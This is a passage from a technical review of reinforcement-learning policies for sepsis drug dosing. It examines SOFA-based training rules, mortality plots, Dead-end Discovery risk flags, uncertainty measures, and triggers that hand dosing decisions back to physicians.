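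Wu and colleagues report that $p$ varied between 0 and 1 during training, so mixed signs may have been rare, but the published equations have no safeguard against them. Mixed signs would arise in states where the patient is likely to survive with one dose and die with another, which is where an error in the target is most harmful. A builder could fix $p$ at 0.5, which should change little because $p$ settled near that value.

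### What the clinician target leaves unchanged

When the severity score is below 5, the algorithm estimates each dose's value by assuming that clinicians make the next decision. This prevents an overestimated Q-value in the next state from being selected by the maximum and carried back into the current estimate. The trained network still recommends the dose with the highest Q-value, so this step does not make the policy copy clinicians.

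A rare dose can still receive the highest estimated value. At the last decision of a stay there is no next treatment, so the clinician target and the learned target are the same, and a few chance survivals after a high vasopressor dose can distort both equally. A developer who wants the policy to follow clinicians in mild illness also has to restrict the final choice, for instance to doses that at least a tenth of clinicians gave in similar states.

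Wu and colleagues used the SOFA score for the rule and the reward but left it out of the patient state, so the network has to infer severity from vital signs and laboratory values. Their list of patient features also omits the current vasopressor dose, which can account for four SOFA points. Two patients might have the same readings even though one has a score of 3 without a vasopressor and the other has a score of 7 on noradrenaline. The rule treats their records differently in training, but the network's inputs do not directly distinguish them.

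Including SOFA in the reward also has the side effect of discouraging vasopressors, whether or not they do harm. During the stay, the algorithm gains 0.6 for each point the score falls and loses 0.6 for each point it rises. A patient with low blood pressure and no vasopressor has one circulation point, and starting low-dose noradrenaline raises this to three. The algorithm therefore loses 1.2 for starting the drug, even if the patient needed it. This penalty is small compared with the reward of 24 for survival.

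### The effect on vasopressor doses

Wu and colleagues compared the doses chosen by clinicians, by WD3QNE and by D3QN, a similar network with neither the mixed target nor the SOFA rule. Clinicians mostly used low vasopressor doses, D3QN used higher ones, and WD3QNE was in between. Wu and colleagues attribute WD3QNE's lower doses, compared with D3QN's, to clinician expertise in mild sepsis.

Their comparison cannot confirm this explanation because it pools patients of every severity, so it does not show whether doses fell at scores below 5, where the rule applies. The mean SOFA score in their cohort was 6.3 (standard deviation 3.4). If the scores were roughly normally distributed, only about 30% would be below 5.

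WD3QNE also differs from D3QN in both its mixed target and its SOFA rule, so either could explain its lower doses. Wu and colleagues trained a version with the mixed target but without the SOFA rule. Its estimated survival was within half a percentage point of WD3QNE's, but they did not show its doses. When Q-values are positive, the mixed target is never lower than D3QN's, so the SOFA rule is the more likely cause. Plotting the doses of WD3QNE with and without the rule, separately for SOFA scores below 5 and for higher scores, would show whether it is.

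### What earlier work found at each severity

Wu and colleagues base their threshold on a finding they attribute to Raghu and colleagues, that agreement between policy and clinicians is associated with better survival only in mild illness. The paper that introduced the severity bands reports something different.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) used data from 17,898 patients in MIMIC-III. They grouped the four-hour steps in the test data by SOFA score (below 5, 5 to 15, and above 15). They then plotted in-hospital mortality against the difference between the recommended dose and the dose the clinician gave at each step. They took low mortality at a difference of zero as a sign that the policy may be valid.

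Raghu and colleagues found that, in the medium-severity band, mortality was lowest where the clinicians' doses agreed with the model's. They called the low-band results less informative, because few patients died and mortality did not vary much with the dose. In the high band, mortality was not lowest where the doses agreed. They attributed this to scarce data and the difficulty of learning a good policy for such ill patients, and wrote that relying on the model there "might not be recommended".

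Wu and colleagues cite *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017), an earlier paper by the same group, for the three bands. Its preprint only plots all patients together. One of the paper's two networks did poorly on fluids, judged by the fact that mortality fell as the recommended and actual doses moved apart. That network also had the higher estimated value, so the two ways of judging a policy disagreed.

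In *medDreamer*, Xu, Perera and colleagues (2025) did find the pattern in mild illness. They trained a policy on 21,233 patients from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the database, and repeated the plot with slightly different bands.

| SOFA band | Raghu and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Few deaths, little variation with dose | Mortality lowest where doses agreed |
| Medium | Mortality lowest where doses agreed | Mortality lowest where doses agreed |
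| High | Mortality not lowest where doses agreed, few data | No consistent pattern |

Xu and colleagues counted deaths within 90 days rather than deaths in hospital. The longer period includes more deaths, which may be one reason the pattern appeared in their low band.

### Why these plots do not show who should decide

Even a clear pattern in mild illness would not support clinician control. When the clinician's dose differed from the learned policy's, the patient received the clinician's dose, and more of those patients died. Taken at face value, that favours the policy, and Raghu and colleagues interpreted the results in their medium-severity band this way. Wu and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of pattern.

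Researchers have also drawn opposite conclusions from the high-severity band. Raghu and colleagues saw a reason to distrust the model, while Xu and colleagues suggested that current treatment of the sickest patients may be suboptimal.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) gives a reason to reject all of these readings. It compares the plot for a learned sepsis policy with plots for two bad policies, one that picks doses at random and one that never treats anyone. All three plots have the same U shape, with mortality lowest where the policy's dose matches the clinician's, and for vasopressors the three curves are indistinguishable.

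The policy that never treats anybody shows how this happens. Suppose 10% of patients given no vasopressor died, compared with 20% of those given a low dose and 45% of those given a high dose, because physicians give more to sicker patients. The policy matches the clinicians' decisions only for the first group, so mortality is lowest at a difference of zero. Other policies produce nearly the same curve because of how the dose levels are defined. Most recorded doses are small, so the typical dose at every level except the highest is close to zero on the scale of the plot.

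Splitting patients by SOFA score does not remove confounding by severity. Patients with scores from 5 to 15 still vary widely, and the sicker ones receive higher doses and die more often, which produces the U shape. Above 15, almost everyone is very ill, so the dose is a weaker sign of who is sicker. Below 5, there may be too few deaths to show a pattern. Differences in severity could therefore produce all three of Raghu and colleagues' results even if the policy were worthless.

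The plots therefore do not support favoring clinicians in either mild or severe cases. The small number of records with severity scores above 15 is a better reason for caution, because it does not depend on how anyone reads the curves.

### The case for clinicians in mild illness

A mildly ill patient will probably survive with ordinary care, so an unusual dose offers little benefit and can do harm. Learned policies also tend to err toward higher doses for these patients. Lu and colleagues described frequent high doses for low-risk patients as clearly harmful and rare in the records. In *Smart Imitator*, clinicians generally gave patients with low or medium SOFA scores either no drug or fluids alone. The learned policies followed the same trend but used more vasopressor, a difference the paper defends by citing trials.

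Wu and colleagues add that the best treatment for severe sepsis is still poorly understood, so an algorithm has less expertise to learn from. Another reason not to train on clinicians' decisions in the sickest patients is that the data do not show when a family, after talking to the physician, had decided to stop extraordinary measures. An algorithm that copied the clinicians could learn to withhold treatment from patients who still wanted it. In *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021), learned policies consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death, while clinicians gave the drugs only about 40% of the time, and much less in the last ten hours. Wu and colleagues excluded patients whose treatment was withdrawn, which helps where the record notes the withdrawal.

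The argument's weak point is its assumption that physicians know the right treatment for mild sepsis. When critics objected that the AI Clinician gave vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure, Komorowski and colleagues replied that the right time to start these drugs was itself uncertain. Since few mildly ill patients die, the records show that ordinary care usually works, but they can hardly show that it works better than the alternatives.

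### The case for clinicians in severe illness

A learned policy is least reliable where it has few similar patients to learn from, and few patients have scores above 15. Lu and colleagues cite mortality of up to 80% in this group and consider it clearly harmful not to give these patients high doses. There is also less time to correct a mistake, because a patient in shock who receives too little vasopressor for four hours may die before the next decision.

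Physicians may not know the best dose in advance, but they can raise the noradrenaline, watch the blood pressure for ten minutes and adjust again. A policy with four-hour steps cannot do this. A physician also knows what the family has decided, whereas a policy without that information may keep recommending vasopressors for a patient who is receiving comfort care.

The policies have not yet been shown to do well in severe cases. They have little data on such cases, and in Lu and colleagues' study they gave too little treatment. This weakens the main objection to deferring to clinicians in severe illness, which is that it removes the policy from the cases where physicians are least certain and it might help most.

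The SOFA rule in WD3QNE determines whose decisions the algorithm learns from, so it is compatible with a run-time trigger that determines who treats the patient. A system can learn from clinicians in mild illness and still defer to them in severe illness.

Since Lu and colleagues found errors at both high and low severity scores, a run-time rule could defer every decision to the clinician above a score of 15. Below 5, it could defer only when the policy recommends starting or increasing a vasopressor, because most other recommendations for these patients will be routine.

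### Writing a trigger that runs at the bedside

Some SOFA thresholds operate at run time without involving a physician. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) evaluates a rule that gives intravenous fluid when the score is 3 or more and none otherwise. The rule's estimated outcome was 65.9, worse than the 62.1 estimated for always giving fluid (lower is better). The outcome is based on SOFA scores, evidently added up over time, since a single score cannot exceed 24. A "SOFA threshold" in a paper may therefore be a rule for choosing treatment, like this one, or a deferral trigger, which determines who makes the decision.

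A deferral trigger needs more than a cut-off. A rule for severe illness might look like this, with illustrative numbers that a builder would have to replace using local data:

- **Score:** Calculate the original SOFA score every four hours, and again whenever a new laboratory result arrives.
- **Start:** Defer as soon as the score is 16 or more.
- **Return:** Let the policy make recommendations again after two scheduled readings in a row of 13 or less, if the physician agrees.
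- **Missing data:** If an organ's points are unknown, assume the worst when deciding whether to defer.

The return condition stops control from switching back and forth. The following hypothetical patient has a score that hovers around the threshold:

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFA score | 14 | 16 | 15 | 16 | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| In charge, single threshold | Policy | Physician | Policy | Physician | Policy | Policy | Policy |
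| In charge, with return condition | Policy | Physician | Physician | Physician | Physician | Physician | Policy |

With a single threshold, control changes four times in 16 hours. Requiring two high readings in a row before the system defers, a rule intended to reduce false alarms, would mean that it never defers for this patient. It is safer for the system to hand control to the clinician quickly and wait longer before taking it back.

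The trigger's timing also depends on the period the score covers. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* used the worst value for each organ in the first 24 hours of intensive care. That works for describing patients at admission, but a trigger has to keep up with later changes. If it uses the worst values of the past 24 hours, the score rises immediately when the patient gets worse but can take a day to fall after an improvement. This delay is acceptable if control passes to the physician when the score is high, but a handover triggered by a low score could come a day late.

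A severity score can be calculated automatically. *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score* describes an algorithm that uses machine learning to remove erroneous measurements and can then produce a score at any point in the stay. A bedside trigger needs a similar check, because one false platelet count could trigger or prevent a handover to the clinician.

### Missing values

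Missing data are common enough to affect how often the system defers. *SOFA-2 reclassification* (Kuzukıran Kocataş, 2026) discusses a large multicentre cohort scored with both versions of SOFA. For one version, 30.2% of admissions lacked all the variables needed for the lung points.

Each missing organ score leaves the total uncertain by up to four points. If the other five organ scores add up to 12 and the lung score is missing, the true total is from 12 to 16. The system keeps control if it assumes normal lungs, but defers to the clinician if it assumes the worst lung score.

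When an organ's value is missing from the severity score, the cautious assumption is the one that brings in the physician. If the physician treats the severely ill, the system should assume the worst value, but if the physician treats the mildly ill, it should assume a normal value, which keeps the score low. Software that fills every gap with a normal value is therefore unsafe when the physician is supposed to treat the severely ill.

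If the system assumed the worst for nearly a third of patients, it would cause many unnecessary handovers, so it should look for a substitute measurement first. According to *SOFA-2 represents meaningful progress toward a more inclusive and equitable global sepsis*, the new score allows a fingertip oxygen reading to replace an arterial blood sample in the lung points, and a missing coma score to count as normal. Counting a missing coma score as normal is reasonable for research, but in a trigger for severe illness it could understate an unconscious patient's score by four points.

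### How a severity trigger fails

Because noradrenaline raises the SOFA score, a policy can affect whether the system defers. Suppose a patient has 12 points from the other organs, a mean arterial pressure of 60 mmHg and no vasopressor. Her low pressure adds one point, for a total of 13. If she receives noradrenaline at 0.2 µg/kg/min, her circulation points rise to four and her total to 16, which triggers deferral. If the policy wrongly withholds the drug, her total stays at 13 and the policy keeps control, so the trigger misses the kind of error it is supposed to catch, undertreatment of the sickest patients.

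A trigger that gives the physician control when illness is mild has the reverse problem. For example, a patient with a score of 4, including one point for low blood pressure, is under the physician's control. When the physician starts low-dose noradrenaline, the circulation points rise from one to three and the total reaches 6. The system then takes over because the physician's treatment raised the score.

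A builder can avoid the first problem by counting four circulation points whenever blood pressure is below the target, regardless of which drug the patient is receiving. Avoiding the second requires a rule that the physician keeps control until they hand it back.

The total also doesn't show which organs are failing. A patient on high-dose noradrenaline with no other organ dysfunction has a score of 4, which WD3QNE's rule counts as mild. Another patient may have 16 points from the lungs, liver, kidneys and brain but normal blood pressure, and need no vasopressor decision. A vasopressor-dosing system that defers to clinicians when the total passes a threshold could therefore defer for the second patient but not for the first.

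The score is also only moderately good at its more usual task, ranking patients by risk of death. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* cites an area under the curve of 0.77 for the original score and 0.79 for SOFA-2. An area of 0.79 means that if one patient died and another survived, SOFA-2 gives the one who died the higher score about 79% of the time, counting ties as half. Predicting death also differs from predicting whether the policy's dose is wrong, and a high score alone does not identify patients whom no treatment can save.

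Developers can test a proposed SOFA threshold by having experts review a sample of the policy's recommendations without seeing the score, then comparing the share of unsafe doses above and below the threshold. If the shares are similar, the trigger catches about as many of the policy's mistakes as handing the same number of decisions to a physician at random.

### The rule applied to the invented patient

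The hypothetical patient for whom the policy recommends raising noradrenaline from level 2 to level 5 has a SOFA score of 9. In WD3QNE's training, a record like hers gets the mixed target, so the learned estimates still determine the target's value.

A run-time trigger with cut-offs at 5 and 15 would not help her either, because her score is between them. If the physician accepts the higher dose, her circulation points rise from three to four and her total rises to 10, still well below the upper cut-off.

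Lowering the upper cut-off to 9 would send this patient's decision to the physician, but it would also send many decisions with routine recommendations. About a quarter of scores would be 9 or higher, assuming a roughly normal distribution with the mean and spread that Wu and colleagues report. The reason to question the recommendation for this patient is that it raises the dose more than fivefold, and a limit on dose changes would catch that at any SOFA score.

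## Flagging states and treatments that carry a high risk of death

A SOFA score measures how ill a patient is, but not how much the next dose will change the chance of survival. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) introduced Dead-end Discovery, a method that estimates the risk of death after each available treatment. It warns about treatments to avoid but does not recommend which one to give.

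Avoiding bad treatments takes less data than finding the best one. An algorithm can recognise a bad dose from the records of enough similar patients who received it and died, but finding the best dose requires estimating how patients would have done on all the others, and the records do not contain most of those cases.

A dead-end is a state from which the patient will die regardless of treatment. The patient may live for hours or days after entering a dead-end, and no bedside sign shows when the patient entered it.

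### Two value functions

Dead-end Discovery learns two sets of Q-values from the same records. For $Q_D$, the reward is −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise. For $Q_R$, it is +1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. $Q_D$ therefore lies between −1 and 0, and $Q_R$ between 0 and 1.

Neither function discounts later rewards, so certain death always has a $Q_D$ of −1, no matter how many steps away it is. With a discount factor of 0.99, a patient certain to die 12 steps later would have a $Q_D$ of about −0.90, the same as a patient with a 90% risk of dying in the next step.

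The Bellman equation for $Q_D$ assumes the safest possible treatment at every later step:

$$Q_D(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r_D(s')+\max_{a'}Q_D(s',a')\big]$$

A patient who dies before the next decision contributes −1 to this sum. So does one who enters a dead-end, because every path from there leads to death. A patient who recovers contributes 0. Anyone else contributes the risk of death that remains under the best later treatment, with a minus sign. Adding these up gives the equation that Fatemi and colleagues prove:

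$$-Q_D(s,a)=F_D(s,a)+P_D(s,a)+M_D(s,a)$$

$F_D$ is the probability of immediate death, $P_D$ the probability of entering a dead-end, and $M_D$ the probability of dying later by some other route despite the best treatment.

Suppose 10% of patients given a certain dose die before the next decision and 20% enter a dead-end. The other 70% reach a state in which the best treatment gives a 90% chance of survival. Then $-Q_D$ is 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.37. If the physician's next treatment gives only a 70% chance of survival, the risk is 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.51. No later decision can bring the risk below 0.37, so $-Q_D$ is the minimum probability of death after that dose.

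Every stay ends in death or recovery, so the exact value of $Q_R$ is always $1+Q_D$, or 0.63 in this example. The second function would be redundant if the exact values were known, but two separately trained neural networks estimate the functions, and the system raises a flag only if both estimates indicate danger.

The proof applies to exact values, but the networks produce estimates. Overestimated Q-values make the risk of death look too low, so Fatemi and colleagues expect them to cause more missed deaths and fewer false alarms. Confounding by severity can have the opposite effect, because it makes the doses given to dying patients look more dangerous than they are.

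### A cap on dangerous treatments

Fatemi and colleagues also use $Q_D$ to limit how often a policy may choose a treatment. They start from a requirement they call treatment security. If a treatment leads to death or a dead-end with probability at least $\lambda$, the policy should choose it with probability at most $1-\lambda$. For example, a policy should choose a treatment with an 80% risk no more than 20% of the time.

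Nobody knows $P_D$ and $F_D$ for a real patient, but $M_D$ cannot be negative, so $-Q_D$ is at least as large as $P_D+F_D$. A policy therefore meets the requirement for every $\lambda$ if it obeys

$$\pi(a\mid s)\le 1+Q_D(s,a)$$

In the example above, the risk of death or a dead end is 30%, so the requirement allows the dose up to 70% of the time. The rule allows it up to 63% of the time, which is stricter than necessary.

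The rule suits policies that choose at random among several treatments, but most sepsis policies always give the same dose in a given state. Such a policy chooses that dose with probability 1, which the rule permits only if $Q_D$ is exactly 0. In a dead-end, the rule sets the limit at 0 for all 25 treatments, including giving no drug, so no policy can obey it. Developers will usually do better to set a threshold on $Q_D$ and have the system call a physician when the value for the recommended dose crosses it.

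### Red and yellow flags

Fatemi and colleagues trained and tested the method on 19,611 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, of whom 1,881 died. They used four-hour steps and the usual 25 treatments. One neural network summarised each patient's past measurements and treatments as a state, from which two others estimated $Q_D$ and $Q_R$. A flag requires both values to cross their thresholds:

| Flag | $Q_D$ at or below | $Q_R$ at or below |
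|---|---|---|
| Red | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Yellow | −0.15 | 0.85 |

The system flags a treatment based on that treatment's own values, and a state based on the median over all 25 treatments. In theory, it should use the maximum for states, because a state's danger depends on its best treatment, but then one overestimated value for a rare dose would be enough to hide a dead-end. With the median, at least 13 of the 25 values have to cross the threshold. The drawback is that the system also flags a state with 13 dangerous doses and 12 safe ones, which is far from a dead-end.

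These thresholds are also far from −1, the value that defines a dead-end. Taken literally, a red flag means a risk of death of at least 25%. MIT News described a dead-end as the point when a patient "will most likely die", which is looser than the formal definition but still stronger than what a red flag indicates.

Even the 25% is not a reliable probability. Because deaths were rare in the data, Fatemi and colleagues added two extra death transitions to every training batch of 64, which made death look more common than it was. They then chose the thresholds that best separated survivors from non-survivors. A hospital with different patients would have to set its own thresholds.

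### How many deaths the flags caught

The test set had 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived. The table gives the percentage whose state had a flag at each time before the end of the record. The yellow columns leave out patients with a red flag.

| Hours before the end | Red, died | Red, survived | Yellow, died | Yellow, survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 9.7% | 1.5% |
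| 24 | 10.6% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 1.4% |
| 12 | 14.7% | 0.2% | 17.1% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 0.3% | 17.6% | 1.5% |

False alarms were rare at any one time, but early warnings were also rare. At 48 hours, about 88% of the patients who later died had no flag of either colour, and four hours before the end about 60% still had none. A system that defers only on these flags would not hand control to the clinician in most cases that end in death.

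Because survivors outnumber deaths by more than nine to one, even a false-positive rate of 0.2% makes a large share of the red flags false. At 48 hours, 2.7% of 282 deaths is 7.6 correct red flags, and 0.2% of 2,660 survivors is 5.3 false ones. About six in ten red flags would therefore be correct, meaning that the patient later died.

That figure is approximate because the percentages cover only patients with at least 48 hours of records. The percentages reported for that time are consistent with about 185 non-survivors, and 2.7% of 185 is only five people. A few more or fewer patients would change the result considerably.

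### Whether the flagged treatments did harm

Fatemi and colleagues also report that, 24 hours before death, 12.2% of the treatments given to non-survivors had a red flag, compared with 0.6% of those given to survivors. They call the flagged treatments detrimental, but the flag alone cannot establish that, because it measures the risk that remains after a treatment, not the risk the treatment adds. If a patient has a 40% risk of death whatever the physician does, even the best treatment gets a red flag.

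At the same time point, 10.6% of non-survivors were in a red-flagged state, where most alternative treatments would also have had a $Q_D$ at or below −0.25. These patients probably received many of the flagged treatments. To judge whether a dose did harm, an auditor has to compare its $Q_D$ with the $Q_D$ of other doses that physicians gave to similar patients.

The researchers made a comparison of this kind and found that the treatments patients received had worse values than the fifth best of the 25. But if all 25 treatments were equally good and their estimates differed only by chance, the fifth best would still have a better estimate than a typical one.

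Decisions to limit treatment also complicate the results. Fatemi and colleagues count the last record of a patient whose death is imminent as a death, including when the patient asked to stop treatment or staff disconnected life support. They published notes on three patients who died. All three sets mention discussions about limiting care, and two of the patients moved to comfort care shortly before death.

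If physicians usually withdraw treatment from a certain kind of patient, nearly all such patients in the records will have died. The method will then label their state a dead-end, even if some could have survived with continued treatment. If a hospital used the label to decide when to stop treatment, the resulting deaths would seem to confirm it. Fatemi and colleagues warn against using the flags alone to exclude anyone from treatment.

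### Why the useful alert comes before the dead-end

By definition, no physician can save a patient who has reached a true dead-end. A flag at that point may prompt a conversation with the family, but handing the dosing decision to a physician cannot change whether the patient survives. The choice of dose matters most just before that point, when only some doses still lead to recovery.

The following hypothetical states have five available doses each:

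| State | $Q_D$ of the five doses | Median | State flag (if $Q_R$ agrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | −0.02, −0.03, −0.03, −0.04, −0.06 | −0.03 | None |
| Turning point | −0.05, −0.08, −0.12, −0.45, −0.60 | −0.12 | None |
| Dead-end | −1, −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1 | Red |

At the turning point, the choice of dose changes the minimum risk of death from 5% to 60%, which makes it a critical decision in the reinforcement-learning sense, yet the median raises no flag. The patient in the dead-end is critically ill, but no such decision remains.

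A deferral trigger should therefore check the recommended dose as well as the state. For example, it could defer to the clinician if the $Q_D$ of the recommended dose is at least 0.10 (an illustrative margin) lower than that of the dose clinicians most often gave in similar states. The usual dose is a better reference than the one with the highest $Q_D$ because more patients received it, which makes its estimate more reliable.

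The test results suggest that many flags come before a dead-end. Fatemi and colleagues examined the hours around the first red or yellow flag in 151 patients, 77 of whom survived. They included only patients with at least 24 hours of records before the flag and 16 hours after it, which excludes anyone who died soon after the flag.

The survivors and non-survivors had similar SOFA scores before the flag, and their scores diverged after it. Their Q-values were also similar beforehand, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers aligned the patients at the moment their values crossed the same thresholds.

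In both groups, the estimated values began to fall four to eight hours before the flag. Physicians sharply increased fluids and vasopressors over the same period. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the choice of treatment may have contributed to the decline, but physicians would also have increased treatment in response to it. Either way, a trigger based on a rapid fall in $Q_D$ could alert the physician sooner than one based on a fixed level, although at four-hour steps it would have only one or two readings from which to detect the fall.

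### A risk-sensitive version

In *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) modified the method to warn earlier. Their version, DistDeD, learns a distribution of possible outcomes for each treatment and averages only the worst part of it, which gives the conditional value at risk (CVaR). With $\alpha=0.1$, the system draws 1,000 values and averages the lowest 100. DistDeD also adds a conservative penalty like the one Kaushik and colleagues used, and flags a state when the medians fall to −0.5 for death and 0.5 for recovery.

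For an outcome with only two possible values, this average has a simple form. If the minimum risk of death is $p$, the exact result for the death function is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=-\min(1,\;p/\alpha)$$

With a risk of 5%, 50 of the 1,000 values are −1, so the lowest 100 average −0.5 and reach the threshold. If the distributions were exact, the method would therefore flag any state in which most doses carry a risk of 5% or more at $\alpha=0.1$. Lowering $\alpha$ has the same effect as choosing a more sensitive threshold for the original $Q_D$. The learned distributions are not exact, so they may carry some extra information, but much of the earlier warning could come from flagging states at a lower risk.

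Killian and colleagues compared the two versions on 6,188 patients from MIMIC-IV, using one-hour steps. The test set had 167 deaths and 1,070 survivors. The original method used its yellow thresholds. Applying the published rates to these numbers gives the following counts of patients flagged at any time during their stay:

| Method | Deaths flagged | Survivors flagged | Share of flagged patients who died |
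|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68 (41%) | 118 (11%) | 37% |
| DistDeD, $\alpha=1$ | 97 (58%) | 175 (16%) | 36% |
| DistDeD, $\alpha=0.5$ | 129 (77%) | 364 (34%) | 26% |
| DistDeD, $\alpha=0.1$ | 152 (91%) | 744 (70%) | 17% |

The most sensitive setting missed only 9% of deaths, but it also flagged most survivors. Of the patients it flagged, 17% died, compared with 13.5% of all patients in the test set, so a flag gives a physician little information. The setting $\alpha=1$, which averages the whole distribution, is more useful. It caught 29 more deaths than the original, and about the same share of its flags were correct.

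Counting false alarms over whole stays is also more realistic than counting them at a single time, because a system that checks a patient's state every hour has dozens of chances to falsely flag someone who survives. Builders should therefore report how many patients get at least one flag during their stay and how many handovers the flags cause per day.

DistDeD flagged patients an average of 10 hours earlier than the original DeD. The lead was similar for survivors and non-survivors, so the earlier warnings did not distinguish the patients who would die. A system that flagged everyone on admission would have an even longer lead, so a fair comparison of warning times has to hold the share of survivors flagged constant.

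The area under the curve, which covers all thresholds, rose from 0.66 to 0.79. Most of this gain does not require CVaR. Adding only the conservative penalty to the original method raised the area to 0.77, as did learning distributions without the penalty. The penalty also needs careful tuning, because DistDeD did worse than the original method when the penalty's weight exceeded 0.2. The SOFA scores achieve a similar area when ranking patients by risk of death, although the patients and methods differ. The case for the more complicated system therefore depends on its separate estimates for each treatment, which no published test has compared with physicians' judgement.

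### What the outcome of a stay can teach

Both versions learn only from whether each patient lived or died. *medR* (2026) describes this signal as weak because a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite the best treatment. In its tests on sepsis and mechanical ventilation, a policy trained on outcomes alone had the lowest return. *medR* instead rewards stabilisation during the stay and uses mortality to check whether the reward leads to a good policy. The drawback of adding such rewards to Dead-end Discovery is that $-Q_D$ would no longer be a probability of death.

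Both versions count only deaths within 48 hours of the last observation, so a patient who leaves intensive care and dies two weeks later counts as a recovery. Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026), in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, found that policies for sedatives and painkillers differed in how they treated patients with many other illnesses. They concluded that training may need to account for outcomes after discharge, even if the main goal is short-term.

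Gross calculated exact survival figures for the ICU-Sepsis benchmark and found a minimum risk of death of 12.5% at the start of treatment. Gross also trained a policy with a shield, a program that checks each chosen action and replaces it if it is not in a set of safe actions. A system designed for deferral could run the same check and call a physician instead of substituting another dose.

### Fixed physiological limits

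A simpler alternative is to set a limit on a measurement. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, required policies to keep blood lactate below 8.5 mmol/L. High lactate is a sign that tissues are short of oxygen, and the risk of death rises with it. Wang and colleagues call the limit conservative, but they also say a level around 8 already indicates critical instability, so a physician who took over at 8.5 would be doing so late.

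The policies chose both the doses and the time until the next decision. Because lactate can exceed the limit between decisions, training used a much lower limit of about 2.8 to 3.5 mmol/L. With eight decisions in 96 hours, the two versions that combined this lower limit with flexible timing kept lactate below 8.5 mmol/L from hour 20 onward in 100% and 99.6% of test runs. The same algorithms with equally spaced decisions did so in only 0.6% and 4.6%.

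These results come from a simulator built from a single patient. In the physiological part of the simulator, vasopressors raise lactate and reduce urine output, and blood pressure is not one of the six state variables. In the trajectories Wang and colleagues published, the policies gave almost no vasopressor. A policy can therefore meet the lactate limit by withholding a drug that a patient in shock needs. Any such limit should be paired with one on blood pressure.

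A fixed limit is still useful as a deferral trigger because it needs no training data, does not depend on the Q-values that produced the recommendation, and lets a physician see at once why the system deferred. But it cannot distinguish a good dose from a bad one for the same patient, and it is only as current as the last blood sample. The two kinds of trigger fail for different reasons, so a system can defer when either one fires.

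### The flags applied to the invented patient

Suppose the networks give the patient with a SOFA score of 9 a median $Q_D$ of −0.18 and a median $Q_R$ of 0.80. Both values are past the yellow thresholds but not the red ones, so her state gets a yellow flag. The two estimates roughly agree, since $1+Q_D$ is 0.82, close to $Q_R$. Her lactate of 4.2 mmol/L is far below the 8.5 limit but above the working limits that Wang and colleagues used in training.

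The yellow flag would bring in a physician where the SOFA cut-offs of 5 and 15 did not, but the system has to check the individual doses to show whether the recommended jump to the highest vasopressor level is the problem. If level 5 has a $Q_D$ of −0.30 and a $Q_R$ of 0.68, the recommendation gets a separate red flag, and if level 3 has values of −0.12 and 0.87, it gets none, so a smaller increase looks safer. This comparison is only as reliable as the estimate for level 5, which may be based on very few patients who went from a low dose to the highest in one step.

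## Deferring where the records hold too little evidence

A risk estimate for the highest noradrenaline level looks just as precise whether it comes from three patients or three hundred. Learned policies tend to overrate doses that few patients received, so a developer can have the system defer to the clinician whenever the records hold too little evidence to support a recommendation.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

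A Q-value can be uncertain because the data are too few or the model is poor (epistemic uncertainty), or because chance affects the patient's course (aleatoric uncertainty). More data could reduce only epistemic uncertainty. Festor, Luise and colleagues (2021) measured the two separately for sepsis dosing in *Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition*.

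Their network predicts a range of possible returns for each dose, where the return is the total future reward for one patient. It describes the range by $N$ quantiles, such as the value that the return stays below in 10% of cases. Training also produces many plausible sets of network weights, $\theta$, instead of one. If $y_i(\theta,s,a)$ is the $i$-th quantile under weights $\theta$, the two uncertainties are

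$$\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}}=\mathbb{E}_i\big[\operatorname{var}_\theta(y_i)\big],\qquad \sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}}=\operatorname{var}_i\big[\mathbb{E}_\theta(y_i)\big]$$

The first formula takes the variance of each quantile across the plausible networks, then averages over the quantiles. The second averages each quantile over the networks, then takes the variance of those averages. The two add up to the total variance.

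Suppose there are only two networks and two quantiles:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Q-value | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose A | −60 and 80 | −60 and 80 | 10 | 0 | 4,900 |
| Dose B | −60 and −60 | 80 and 80 | 10 | 4,900 | 0 |

Every network predicts that dose A could turn out well or badly. For dose B, each network predicts a single outcome, but the predictions conflict. An algorithm that compares only Q-values would treat the doses as equal.

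A clinician should respond to the two cases differently. With dose A, the recommendation may be sound, but Festor and colleagues advise watching the patient's progress with particular care, which in practice means checking again sooner. With dose B, the model has too little information, and they advise clinicians not to give its output much weight. Only the second case is a reason to defer, because the uncertainty in the first comes from chance, which a physician who takes over cannot remove.

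Aleatoric uncertainty would also be a poor trigger for deferral in the sickest patients. With a reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, its variance is 10,000 if the patient has an even chance of survival, 3,600 at a 90% chance, and zero if death is certain. Similarly, *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* found that in patients who died, the spread of predicted outcomes fell sharply as death approached, while the model's epistemic uncertainty rose.

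### Disagreement between networks as a trigger

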